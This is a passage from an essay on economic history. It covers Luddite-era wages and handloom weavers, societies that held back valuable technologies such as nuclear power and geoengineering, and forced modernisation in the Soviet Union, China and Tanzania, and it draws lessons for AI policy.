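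Any delay the labourers won came with severe punishment. Courts sentenced 252 people to death, and the authorities executed 19 of them and transported nearly 500 other people to Australia. The unrest probably helped to persuade Parliament to pass the Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote to middle-class men but not to farm labourers. In 1834 Parliament made poor relief harsher.

### Sixty years of slow wage growth

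Whether the machine breakers were right to worry depends partly on what happened to wages. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while average wages, adjusted for the cost of living, rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and wages, adjusted in the same way, by 123 percent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described how factory owners grew rich while their workers stayed poor.

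Allen argues that new technology made capital, such as machines and factories, more valuable, so profits rose. They grew from about 20 percent of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40 percent in the mid-nineteenth. Property owners did most of the saving, and they invested their profits in more machines and factories. In his model, this investment eventually gave the country enough capital to use the new technology fully, and further growth then raised wages and ended the decades of inequality.

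Other economists dispute both the output and the wage figures. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, used Allen's method to recalculate the rise in output per worker as 39 percent. Estimates of the rise in real wages over the same sixty years vary much more. Charles Feinstein's figure is 12 percent, which Allen's cost-of-living index raises to 18. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35 percent, and Gregory Clark 46.5 percent. If Clark is right, there was no pause in wage growth. Allen rejects Clark's series, and Crafts, although a critic of Allen, sees no good reason to prefer Clark's estimate or Humphries and Weisdorf's.

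Crafts has a more basic objection, which concerns the share of national income that went to workers. That share is

labour's share = (w/p) / (Y/L)

where w is the money wage, p is the price of what the economy produces, and Y/L is output per worker. Allen had to use the price of what workers bought, because good figures for p did not yet exist. The two prices diverged as cotton goods became much cheaper. Suppose that a worker's wage stays the same while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread does not change. The employer now has to sell twice as much cloth to pay that wage, but a worker who spends most of it on bread is hardly better off.

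With the newer price data, Crafts finds that labour's share of income rose slightly, from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860. Allen had estimated that it fell to 44.4 percent. The share going to profits still grew, but mostly at the expense of landowners. Crafts concludes that wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did, and that economists who fear AI will enrich employers at workers' expense should look for another precedent. He adds that in earlier centuries, such fast population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter.

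This changes the explanation for slow wage growth, but workers still gained little. By Crafts's own figures, average real wages rose by less than 12 percent in the fifty years to 1820.

### The handloom weavers

Averages also hide the people who lost most. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, follow the cotton weavers, who at first gained from machinery. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century, but only 300 by about 1795. Cheap yarn created a huge demand for weavers, who had what historians call a golden age, working perhaps four days a week in their own homes.

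A handloom weaver's weekly earnings fell from about 240 old pence (one pound) in 1806 to 99 pence by 1820. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly income could buy 100 pounds of flour or 55 pounds of meat around 1800, and less than half as much food by the early 1820s. Some weavers responded by working up to 16 hours a day. Cotton factory workers earned about 120 pence a week throughout.

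Weavers did not leave the trade in large numbers. Their numbers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820 and stayed near that level into the 1830s. Factory owners had few jobs for them and preferred to hire women and children, whom they could pay less. Many weavers also hated the idea of factory work. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) describes what they stood to lose, including control over their hours and a family life organised around the loom.

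Acemoglu and Johnson's own figures suggest that the power loom, which they blame for the collapse in pay, wasn't the main cause before 1820. In that year factories employed only about 11,000 weavers, fewer than one for every twenty handloom weavers. Meanwhile, new workers had crowded into the trade because it was easy to learn, and war had disrupted exports. Power looms became common in the 1820s and kept handloom wages from ever recovering. The weavers' experience therefore shows how badly a skilled group can fare during industrialisation, but automation caused only part of their loss.

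### Why the gains eventually spread

The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. Two years later he withdrew that opinion in a new chapter of his main book. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed his mind, and they build on his revised view. Employers decide how many people to hire, and at what wage, by considering how much one more worker would add to output. Automation can reduce that amount even as it raises average output per worker. For example, a fully automatic mill with one watchman has very high output per worker, but its owner has no reason to hire a second.

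In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, wages rise with productivity when technology creates new tasks for people as well as taking over old ones, and when workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. Neither condition held in 1810. Fewer than one man in ten could vote, and unions were illegal. After about 1850, railways and heavy industry needed people to design, repair and manage things that had not existed before. Unions gained legal rights and more men gained the vote. Acemoglu and Johnson stress that inventors and employers chose which machines to develop and how to run their factories, and could have chosen differently.

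The timing fits the first condition better than the second. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that average real wages were rising steadily by the late 1830s, as railway building began. But most working men in towns could not vote until 1867, and unions had little legal security until 1871. Political power may explain why wages kept up with productivity later in the century and why workers won shorter hours, but it can't easily explain why wages began to rise. Allen's model explains the turning point through investment alone. New industries, more capital and political reform all arrived within a few decades, so one country's history can't show how much each contributed.

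### Two lessons for AI

In the debate over AI, people who think the Luddites were wrong cite the long-run effects of technology. *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in its title that technology "makes lives better, not worse". According to the investment newsletter Schiff Sovereign, total employment has risen with every major technological advance. ITIF (2020), a pro-innovation think tank, used Crafts's figures to answer people who cite the Industrial Revolution as a reason to doubt that AI will help ordinary workers.

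Others point to the people who did not live to see the long run. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) argues that the Luddites feared losing control over their livelihoods to a few business owners backed by the state, and that the public should not let companies alone decide how to deploy AI. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), Merchant describes employers using AI to weaken workers' position. Wooldridge more cautiously concludes that governments that ignore such grievances should expect a violent backlash.

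The main figures support different claims:

| Evidence | Change | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Real wages, 1840–1900 (Allen) | Up 123% | Later generations gained a great deal |
| Real wages and output per worker, 1780–1840 (Allen) | Up 12% and 46% | Workers waited decades while profits grew |
| Real wages, 1780–1840 (Clark's estimate, reported by Crafts) | Up 46.5% | Workers shared in the gains from the start |
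| Labour's share of income, 1800–1860 (Crafts) | From 55.8% to 60.2% | Slow productivity growth held wages back |
| Handloom weavers' weekly pay, 1806–1820 (Acemoglu and Johnson) | From 240 to 99 pence | Some workers lost heavily, whatever happened on average |

The long-run gains and the weavers' losses are both well established, so the two camps disagree mostly about which matters more. A weaver who was 20 in 1800 was 60 before average wages began to grow quickly. Employment figures are a poor measure of this kind of harm, because the number of handloom weavers rose while their pay collapsed. So even if Friedberg is right that AI is not destroying jobs, people in some occupations could still be losing much of their income.

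The case for the Luddites is incomplete, because evidence that mechanisation hurt weavers does not show that stopping it would have been better. Millions of people got cheaper clothes, and if Allen is right, the later rise in wages depended on earlier investment in machines. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, takes a middle position, expecting AI to cause disruption first and growth in the long run, with institutions determining who benefits. But the claim that everyone gains eventually assumes that technology will again create enough new work for people. British history doesn't guarantee that, because AI might learn the new tasks too.

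People also disagree about who today's Luddites are. Goedecke (2026) argues in *Software engineers don't get to be Luddites about AI* that programmers who identify with the weavers have spent decades automating other people's jobs, and so resemble the mechanics who built the power looms. Employers replaced many of those mechanics with less skilled workers too, about fifty years after the Luddite attacks.

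Parliament had options besides banning machines or hanging the people who broke them. It could have let workers negotiate over new machinery, as many unions did in the twentieth century, or compensated those who lost their trades. The minimum wage the weavers requested would not have banned any looms, though it might have hastened the weavers' replacement by raising the price of handwoven cloth.

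## When have societies held back a valuable technology?

The Luddites failed to stop machines that their employers wanted to use. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might develop, collects cases of successful resistance in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. In these cases, somebody could expect to gain a great deal from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about harm that would not directly affect them. Such cases matter for AI because the size of the possible gains is a main reason to think that nobody will hold back.

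Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote three case studies for the project under the title *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). They cover nuclear power, geoengineering and a fast method of testing vaccines.

### Nuclear power

Countries with access to the same reactors made different choices. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government announced a huge nuclear programme without public or parliamentary debate, and nuclear plants came to supply 70 percent of the country's electricity. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and Italy shut its four plants by 1990. Germany decided to close its plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident and shut the last one in April 2023.

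The United States never banned nuclear power, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger estimates what the country gave up by assuming that, under better rules, nuclear electricity would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal. Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year. If a fifth of that moved from coal to nuclear power, the yearly saving would be

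4 billion × 0.2 × $20 = $16 billion

The switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. Replacing gas instead of coal would save little money and prevent about 2,000 deaths.

This estimate depends on regulation being the main reason reactors became expensive. Noahpinion's *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* reports another explanation, that companies build reactors on site and so learn less from experience than manufacturers do in factories. Even South Korea has cut its costs by only about 1 percent a year. But Heninger notes that South Korean reactors cost about a quarter as much to build as American ones, and slow learning can't easily explain such a large gap.

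Weak demand also held back nuclear power. American electricity use grew more slowly after 1973, and power companies cancelled dozens of reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* (Jamison, 2026) describes how large technology companies are now embracing nuclear power because AI data centres need so much electricity. Some of the apparent restraint may therefore have been due to weak demand.

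The German and Italian cases fit the project's definition only loosely, because many voters there feared for their own safety and were not giving up cheap electricity purely for the sake of others.

### Geoengineering and vaccine trials

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counteract global warming. The most discussed method is spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. Heninger's geoengineering study puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

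Scientists were the first to hold back geoengineering, through a taboo that kept the number of papers on it to one or two a year until 2006. Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, published one that year, and by 2009 the number exceeded 50 a year. Researchers attempted two outdoor experiments between 2010 and 2023, but environmental groups campaigned against them and neither took place. Governments say they know too little about the risks to go ahead with geoengineering, but opponents block the experiments that might help them learn more.

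The trillions are benefits to the whole world, so they overstate the temptation for any one country. Heninger estimates that a single large country would gain a net of around $10 billion a year, and it would also bear some of the risks. The restraint may be weakening, as *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) reports growing investment in the field.

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. Such a trial takes about two months and needs far fewer people than an ordinary trial, in which researchers wait for volunteers to catch the disease naturally. After several scandals over unethical experiments, the US Congress passed a law in 1974 that established review boards to approve or reject medical research on people. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people volunteered for challenge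 trials, but the first one began only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

In his vaccine study, Heninger estimates that challenge trials could have made COVID-19 vaccines available two months earlier, a gain worth $0.8–1.8 trillion to the United States alone. This is probably too high. He assumes that researchers could have been ready to start the trials by July 2020, but he also reports that preparation takes at least eight months. A team that started in March 2020 would have been ready no earlier than November, when Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial. Heninger describes a faster plan, exposing volunteers directly to people with the disease, but calls it very speculative. His estimates of how many American lives the two months would have saved range from 20,000 to about 110,000, depending on the method.

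### How opponents succeeded

In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa, also of AI Impacts, draws general lessons from the three studies. He thinks social norms are especially powerful when they support enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would face legal penalties and lose its standing among doctors, and it might not survive. Scientists have the most influence while a field is young and small, as the taboo on geoengineering papers suggests. Opponents of a technology can cite a single disaster for decades.

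Regulators' incentives can encourage restraint. People blame a review board for approving a harmful experiment but seldom thank it for approving a useful one, so boards tend to be cautious. Restraint can also reinforce itself. When countries build few nuclear reactors, engineers have fewer chances to make them cheaper, and high prices then discourage new orders.

Korzekwa is most unsure about who would have received the gains. Getting vaccines sooner would have been worth a great deal to the public, but it is unclear how much Pfizer or Moderna would have earned from it. He expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering. If he is right, AI companies would face a stronger temptation to go ahead than power companies did.

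### A longer list of cases

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has compiled a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. He says many of them need further analysis. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), he sorts long delays by their apparent causes.

| Apparent cause of delay | Maas's example |
|---|---|
| Nobody noticed a simple invention | The flying shuttle, which reached weaving in 1733, after 5,000 years |
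| Uncertainty about the law | Mechanised sawmills, which people in England wrongly believed Parliament had banned |
| Local culture | Electric cars in the United States, which lost to petrol cars that seemed more masculine |
| Government policy | Tokugawa Japan's supposed ban on firearms |
| Political infighting | India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's early long-range missiles |
| Earlier technical choices | Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, which lost early funding and attention to a rival approach |

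Few of these cases count as restraint. A society cannot reject an invention that nobody has thought of, and the Tokugawa never gave up their guns.

Maas also lists technologies that governments considered and deliberately dropped. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but no one built it. The United States tried to control the weather during the Vietnam War, but treaties ended those attempts. Between 31 and 38 countries started or considered a nuclear weapons programme, and most abandoned it.

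Sceptics reply that governments drop technologies because they don't work or aren't worthwhile, and would have raced to build them otherwise. Maas accepts that this is true of some cases, but argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because hardly anyone remembers the weapons that armies never built. Missing records also make it harder for him to establish why a government gave a technology up.

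### Restraint or lack of demand?

To tell restraint from lack of demand, we can ask whether the technology worked, whether anyone stood to gain from it, and whether an identifiable person or body rejected it because of the harm it might do. The electric car worked. In 1900 petrol cars were only 20 percent of American car production, and electric and steam cars made up the rest. Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles* reports that by the 1910s an electric car could travel about 90 miles on one charge.

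Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, used data on more than 36,000 American car models to find out why manufacturers chose petrol. Electric cars were more expensive, but not in relation to their performance. Charging them was the bigger problem, because private utilities saw little profit in supplying households, and most homes still had poor electricity or none in the early 1930s. Manufacturers could therefore sell electric cars mainly in cities. In a simulation where the electricity grid spread 15 or 20 years earlier, conditions favoured electric cars, especially in metropolitan areas. This counts against Maas's explanation, because a better grid would not have made petrol cars seem less masculine, though a simulation can't prove what would have happened.

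Manufacturers and buyers chose cars that suited the power lines they had. The case of electric cars shows that a useful technology can lose for reasons a government could have changed. It isn't an example of restraint either, because no one gave up electric cars to protect other people.

Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, are harder to classify. In *Death Dust*, Meyer, Bidgood and Potter describe how the United States and the Soviet Union both developed and tested these weapons before abandoning them. The weapons were therefore feasible, and both countries decided against them. But both also had nuclear bombs, so they gave up little. We would need evidence of the decision-makers' reasons to count this as moral restraint.

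### International control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a much harder test of restraint, because they worked and powerful states wanted them. In March 1946 the US government published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, for which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did much of the technical thinking. The report proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could carry out only safer activities, such as medical research, and would need a licence even for those.

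The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 argued that inspection alone would fail. If countries could legally run dangerous nuclear plants, inspectors would have to work out whether each plant had a hidden military purpose. If only an international authority could run them, finding any national plant would prove a violation, and other countries would have time to respond before the violator had a bomb.

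Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted all countries to destroy their bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. The American proposal would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States was still armed, and the Soviet proposal would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check on Soviet laboratories.

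The negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Besides the Soviet belief that the plan was unfair, explanations in the works reviewed by Hatz include worsening relations between the two countries, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. A fairer plan might have failed too, since Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945.

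The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, demanded much less. It allowed the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons to keep them, but any of the five that joined had to negotiate towards disarmament. Other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA safeguards in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes the treaty's early weaknesses: it had no effective means of verification, it was due to last only 25 years, and France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes had not joined.

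According to a study that Hatz reviews, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible because by then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. In 1963 President Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, but today nine do. The treaty only partly explains this low number, because many members had never wanted a bomb, and American pressure and promises of protection dissuaded others, such as South Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

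The treaty also did little to restrain the countries that already had nuclear weapons, whose arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads by 1986. It is therefore a precedent for leading AI powers agreeing to keep dangerous systems from everyone else. Persuading those powers themselves to stop would be closer to what Acheson and Lilienthal attempted.

### Stopping inventions and stopping copies

Heninger (2023) argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that regulation can prevent innovation more easily than it can stop an existing technology from spreading. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities that have the necessary skills, money and suppliers. If regulation destroys such a cluster, it usually doesn't re-form in another country. Copying is easier because the designs exist and the benefits are clear.

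Nuclear power supports this argument. American rules applied only in the United States, yet countries that build reactors today still use designs developed before 1970. Nuclear weapons fit it less well. Governments failed to stop the invention of the hydrogen bomb, but they have kept most countries from copying even the earlier atomic bomb. Heninger himself calls this evidence mixed and points out that India, Pakistan and North Korea seem to have reached only the level the superpowers had in the 1940s and 1950s.

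If Heninger is right, a government that wants to prevent a dangerous kind of AI should act before anyone has built it. Once it exists, anyone who obtains its weights (the numbers that training produces) can copy it perfectly. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objects that enforcing an indefinite ban would probably require a worldwide police state. One worry is that better methods will eventually let people build advanced AI on a personal computer. Heninger replies that methods would improve much more slowly once money and talent had moved to other industries. In most of his historical examples, the restraint lasted about 50 years, so they are weak evidence about a permanent ban.

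### Four conditions, applied to AI

Societies have held back technologies most successfully when few actors could build them, outsiders could see what those actors were doing, people shared a fear of the technology, and substitutes were available. Not every successful case met all four conditions.

Few groups could do advanced genetic engineering in 1974, when leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues to pause some experiments. The pause held until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year. AI also meets this condition for now, because few groups can afford the chips needed to train a leading model. Heninger notes that only one or a few companies in the world can carry out some stages of the supply chain. More efficient methods could allow more groups to train leading models.

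Outsiders can see only part of AI development. Large data centres are hard to hide, but Korzekwa points out that one training a new AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Carlsmith acknowledges in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that research on better algorithms is even harder to monitor. The Soviet Union showed how serious this weakness can be when it signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and secretly went on developing them. Baker, in a study that Hatz reviews, is more hopeful about AI and argues that inspectors could monitor it if they concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods in advance.

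There is little shared fear of AI. Hiroshima showed every government what an atomic bomb could do, and no event has produced similar agreement about AI. Fear can restrain people even when it is exaggerated. The Japanese government has confirmed only one death from radiation at Fukushima, yet the accident led Germany to phase out nuclear power.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses a simple model to show why shared beliefs matter. Suppose two rival countries each put the risk of human extinction at 50 percent if they build superintelligent AI first, 60 percent if the other does, and 10 percent if neither races. A country that expects its rival to race has a reason to race too. But if it expects its rival to hold back, racing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 percent, so it has a strong reason to hold back as well. Restraint can then last without a world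 government, as long as each side trusts the other. It breaks down if one side thinks the danger is imaginary and races anyway.

Substitutes made the earlier cases of restraint easier. Countries that rejected nuclear power burned coal and gas, and vaccine developers ran ordinary trials. In 1987 governments agreed to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, while manufacturers were already working on replacements. For AI, some researchers propose building specialised tools instead of systems that are general, autonomous and highly capable. Carlsmith thinks such tools could provide many of the same benefits, but expects the sacrifice to be larger than supporters hope.

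Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee restraint. In 1949 only the United States and the Soviet Union had a realistic chance of building a hydrogen bomb, and each could detect the other's tests. Oppenheimer and other government advisers warned that the weapon might be used to exterminate civilians, and thought that existing atomic bombs were enough to deter an attack. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work to go ahead, largely because he feared the Soviet Union would build one first. Both countries had tested one by 1955.

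AI Impacts' three cases involved much less of the military-economic competition that Dafoe describes. A country without nuclear power may pay more for electricity, but it doesn't become easier to invade. Governments that see AI as a source of military power are in a position more like Truman's.

Restraint may also need to be more complete for AI than for earlier technologies. Korzekwa observes that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount people built, so that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one. In such cases, restraint in most countries removes most of the danger. If a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, the danger would remain even if only one country or company refused to hold back.

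## What happened when states forced modernisation from above?

Some governments have forced new technologies on people who had not asked for them. Meiji Japan did this with fairly few deaths. In the twentieth century the Soviet Union and China tried to industrialise much faster, and tens of millions of people died in the famines that followed. Tanzania's government moved millions of farmers into planned villages, with far fewer deaths but poor results. South Korea's dictatorship also forced rapid industrialisation, but the industries it built have lasted.

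### Soviet industrialisation from 1928

In 1928 most Soviet workers were peasants. Stalin's first five-year plan set ambitious targets for steel, coal and machinery, and his government took much of what it needed from the countryside. From late 1929 officials forced peasants to hand over their land and animals to collective farms. The farms had to sell grain to the state at below-market prices, and the government exported some of it to buy foreign machinery. VoxEU's *Stalin and Soviet industrialisation*, a column by four economists, adds that poverty was supposed to give peasants a reason to move to the cities.

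Peasants fought back, with more than 6,500 riots in March 1930 alone. Stalin blamed overzealous local officials and let many families leave the collective farms, but he soon resumed the campaign. Harvests fell while the state kept collecting grain, and a famine in 1932–33 killed between 5 and 10.8 million people. *New Russian Economic History* (Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, 2024) gives that range and also reports about a million political executions under Stalin and the deportation of 2.5 million kulaks, as officials called better-off peasants.

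Soviet industry grew quickly. According to *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012), output per person rose by 80 percent between 1928 and 1940. By 1940 the country made 4.5 times as much pig iron and nine times as much electricity as in 1928.

### Did Stalin's policies raise growth?

A poor country can grow simply by moving people from farms to factories. In 1928 farming employed 87 percent of Soviet workers but produced only 48 percent of output, so the average worker outside farming produced about seven times as much. If productivity in each sector had stayed the same, moving 20 percent of all workers out of farming would have raised total output by

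20 × (52/13) − 20 × (48/87) ≈ 69 percent

But productivity changed, and Russia might have moved its workers without Stalin. Cheremukhin, Golosov, Guriev and Tsyvinski examined both points in *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (2017). They divided the economy into farming and everything else, and measured how far each sector departed from a competitive market. City wages, for example, were twice as high as farm wages between 1885 and 1913, which suggests that something kept people from moving. The economists then assumed that these obstacles and the productivity growth from before the First World War had continued until 1940.

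In Broadstreet's interview *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?*, Guriev explains that the real Soviet economy only slightly outperformed this imaginary Tsarist one. Stalin's government was very effective at moving workers from farming into industry, but productivity in both sectors fell well below its earlier trend. Under the Tsars, industry had stayed small mainly because a few protected firms held monopolies. Without those monopolies, Russian output per person in 1940 would have been about 50 percent higher in the model than the level the Soviet Union reached.

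Output is also a poor measure of how people lived, because the state invested so much of it. In an earlier version of the work, the economists estimated the effect on living standards, leaving out the deaths. By their estimate, Soviet citizens lost the equivalent of 24 percent of their consumption between 1928 and 1940. Even without the Second World War, and with continued growth, a person born in 1928 would have been about 1 percent worse off over a lifetime than under the Tsarist trend.

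Other researchers judge the Soviet record more favourably. The economic historian Robert Allen counts the Soviet Union among the most successful developing countries of the twentieth century. Zhuravskaya and colleagues describe a study by Korolev that used the growth of other countries to estimate how Russia would have grown without the 1917 revolution. Most of its estimates for the 1930s are lower than what the Soviet Union achieved, though they vary with the method. But even Allen thinks the country would have done better if it had avoided collectivisation and kept the New Economic Policy of the 1920s, which allowed peasants to sell grain privately.

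Stalin justified the haste on military grounds. In 1931 he said the country was fifty to a hundred years behind its rivals and had ten years to catch up or be crushed. Germany invaded ten years later. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* calls the heavy industry at Magnitogorsk, a steel city built far from the western border, "a priceless asset for the world" in that war. A model of economic growth does not assign extra value to steel that helps win a war, so this is a fair objection to judging the policy by such a model. The military argument justifies the steelworks better than it justifies collectivisation, which reduced the harvests that were supposed to pay for them.

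### China's Great Leap Forward

China's Communist government copied much of the Soviet programme. In 1958 its leader, Mao Zedong, launched the Great Leap Forward, hoping to overtake Britain in steel production within fifteen years. Officials merged farms into huge communes with shared kitchens. They also sent tens of millions of people to build dams and to smelt iron in backyard furnaces, which produced mostly useless metal. Grain output per person fell by about 15 percent in 1959. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the famine of 1959–61.

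Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) argue in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* that this fall in output was too small to explain so many deaths. After the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, enough grain remained to give rural people an average of 2,329 calories a day. By their estimate, the average person needed 1,871 calories for heavy work and healthy growth, and 804 to stay alive. The 804 figure looks very low, but the average supply exceeded even the higher one. Some places must therefore have had far less than others. Surprisingly, death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person.

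Meng and colleagues blame the way the state collected grain. Planners set each region's quota in advance, using harvests from two or more years earlier, and took a larger share from productive regions. They could not easily lower a quota when the harvest was poor. In a simplified example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food. The harvest is normal in four years out of five and 20 percent smaller in the fifth. The planners choose quotas that give all three places the same amount on average.

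| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | gives 106 | gives 29 | receives 134 |
| Food in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Food in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In a bad year, region A grows much more than region B but has less to eat, and its people starve. If officials could adjust the quotas after the harvest, they could divide the country's 336 tons evenly, giving each place 112 tons.

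To test this explanation, the economists estimated how much grain per person the planners had expected from each province:

expected output = (output two years earlier) × (1 + g)²

Here g is the average of the province's growth rates two, three and four years earlier. A province that had produced 300 kilograms per person and was growing at 4 percent a year would have an expected output of about 324. If it actually produced 260, the shortfall would be 64.

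Death rates were generally higher where the shortfall was larger, although in the economists' basic estimate they were highest with shortfalls of 30 to 50 kilograms per person and somewhat lower with the largest ones. The economists attribute 32 to 43 percent of the famine's deaths to this mechanism. That leaves more than half to other causes, such as provincial leaders who seized extra grain to prove their loyalty.

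Local leaders knew far more about their harvests than the government in Beijing did. Some under-reported so that they could keep grain, while others over-reported to win favour. Fixed quotas served a purpose by making these lies less useful, but they also meant that an honest report of a bad harvest made no difference.

Political decisions made the problem worse. A purge in 1957 had removed many of the officials who compiled statistics, and Mao cut meetings of the party's top committee from twice a week to six times a year. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned other leaders of the danger. Mao dismissed him, and the state took a larger share of that autumn's harvest than it had the year before.

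The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after a large proportion of the victims had died. It then let families cook for themselves again, and in 1961 it sent grain to the villages and began importing more grain than it exported. By 1965 it had cut the share of the harvest it took from almost 30 percent to about 10 percent. The quotas remained rigid, but they now left villages enough grain to survive a bad year, and China has had no famine since.

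### Moving Tanzania's farmers into villages

Most Tanzanian farmers in the 1960s lived in scattered homesteads. Julius Nyerere, the country's first president, wanted them to live and farm together in villages, where the government could provide schools, clinics and clean water. He called this *ujamaa*, or familyhood, and at first insisted that it be voluntary. In the south-west, a group of villages called the Ruvuma Development Association had already organised communal farming for themselves. The ruling party disbanded the association in 1969 because it would not submit to party control.

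Few other farmers volunteered, and in 1973 Nyerere ordered the whole rural population to move into villages by the end of 1976. Soldiers and party militia loaded families onto trucks, and in some districts they burned houses to stop people from returning. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott estimates that at least five million people moved.

Planners often placed the new villages in straight lines along main roads, where officials could reach them easily. Many sites had poor soil or too little water, and some farmers had to walk for hours to their old fields. Their knowledge of the old land, such as which slope held moisture in a dry year, was also much less useful. Food production fell, and the government had to import large amounts of grain in 1974 and 1975. Drought contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the shortage villagisation caused.

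The policy did not lead to mass starvation. Nyerere's government was poorer and much less violent than Stalin's or Mao's, and farmers found ways around its orders. They neglected the communal fields, sold crops illegally and sometimes moved back home. Scott thinks this evasion made the scheme less destructive than it would have been if carried out as designed. More children also went to school, partly because they now lived near one.

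### Scott's explanation

Scott argues that the most disastrous plans to improve people's lives combined four elements. The state simplified society so that officials could record and control it, for example with population registers and standard plots of land. Its leaders believed in what Scott calls high modernism, extreme confidence that experts can redesign society on scientific principles. They had enough unchecked power to impose their design, and society was too weak to resist.

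Eighteenth-century Prussian forestry, as retold by Alexander (2017) in *Book Review*, shows how a simplified plan can fail. Officials cleared natural forests and planted Norway spruce in a grid because it produced the most timber. The first trees grew well, but later ones did badly because the foresters had removed the plants and animals that kept the soil healthy. Scott argues that planners make the same mistake with people when they ignore practical local knowledge.

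The three programmes show his four elements to different degrees.

| Element | Soviet Union | China | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified plan | Grain quotas for large collective farms | Quotas fixed before the harvest | Standard villages along roads |
| Faith in technical design | Giant mechanised farms | Communes, backyard furnaces and untested farming methods | Modern farming in planned villages |
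| Unchecked power | Extreme | Extreme | One-party rule, with less violence |
| Society unable to resist | Mostly, after the state crushed the riots of 1930 | Almost completely | Only partly, because farmers evaded the rules |

Deaths in the three countries follow the last two rows much more closely than the first two. This supports a complaint in *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets*, which compares Scott's list to saying that the worst wildfires need undergrowth, a dry season, strong winds and "a committed arsonist". On this view, Scott should mainly have blamed authoritarian government, because democracies also keep registers and employ confident experts. Scott does list unchecked power, so the disagreement is about emphasis, but it affects whether a reader should distrust all large plans or only those that nobody can oppose.

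In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, the economist DeLong (1999) admires Scott's book but places it at the end of a long campaign by Austrian economists against central planning. Friedrich Hayek, the best known of them, argued in 1945 that no planner can collect the knowledge scattered among millions of people, whereas market prices let people act on it. DeLong thinks Scott owes more to this tradition than he admits. Scott distrusts big business as well as the state, because large companies also impose standard products and methods.

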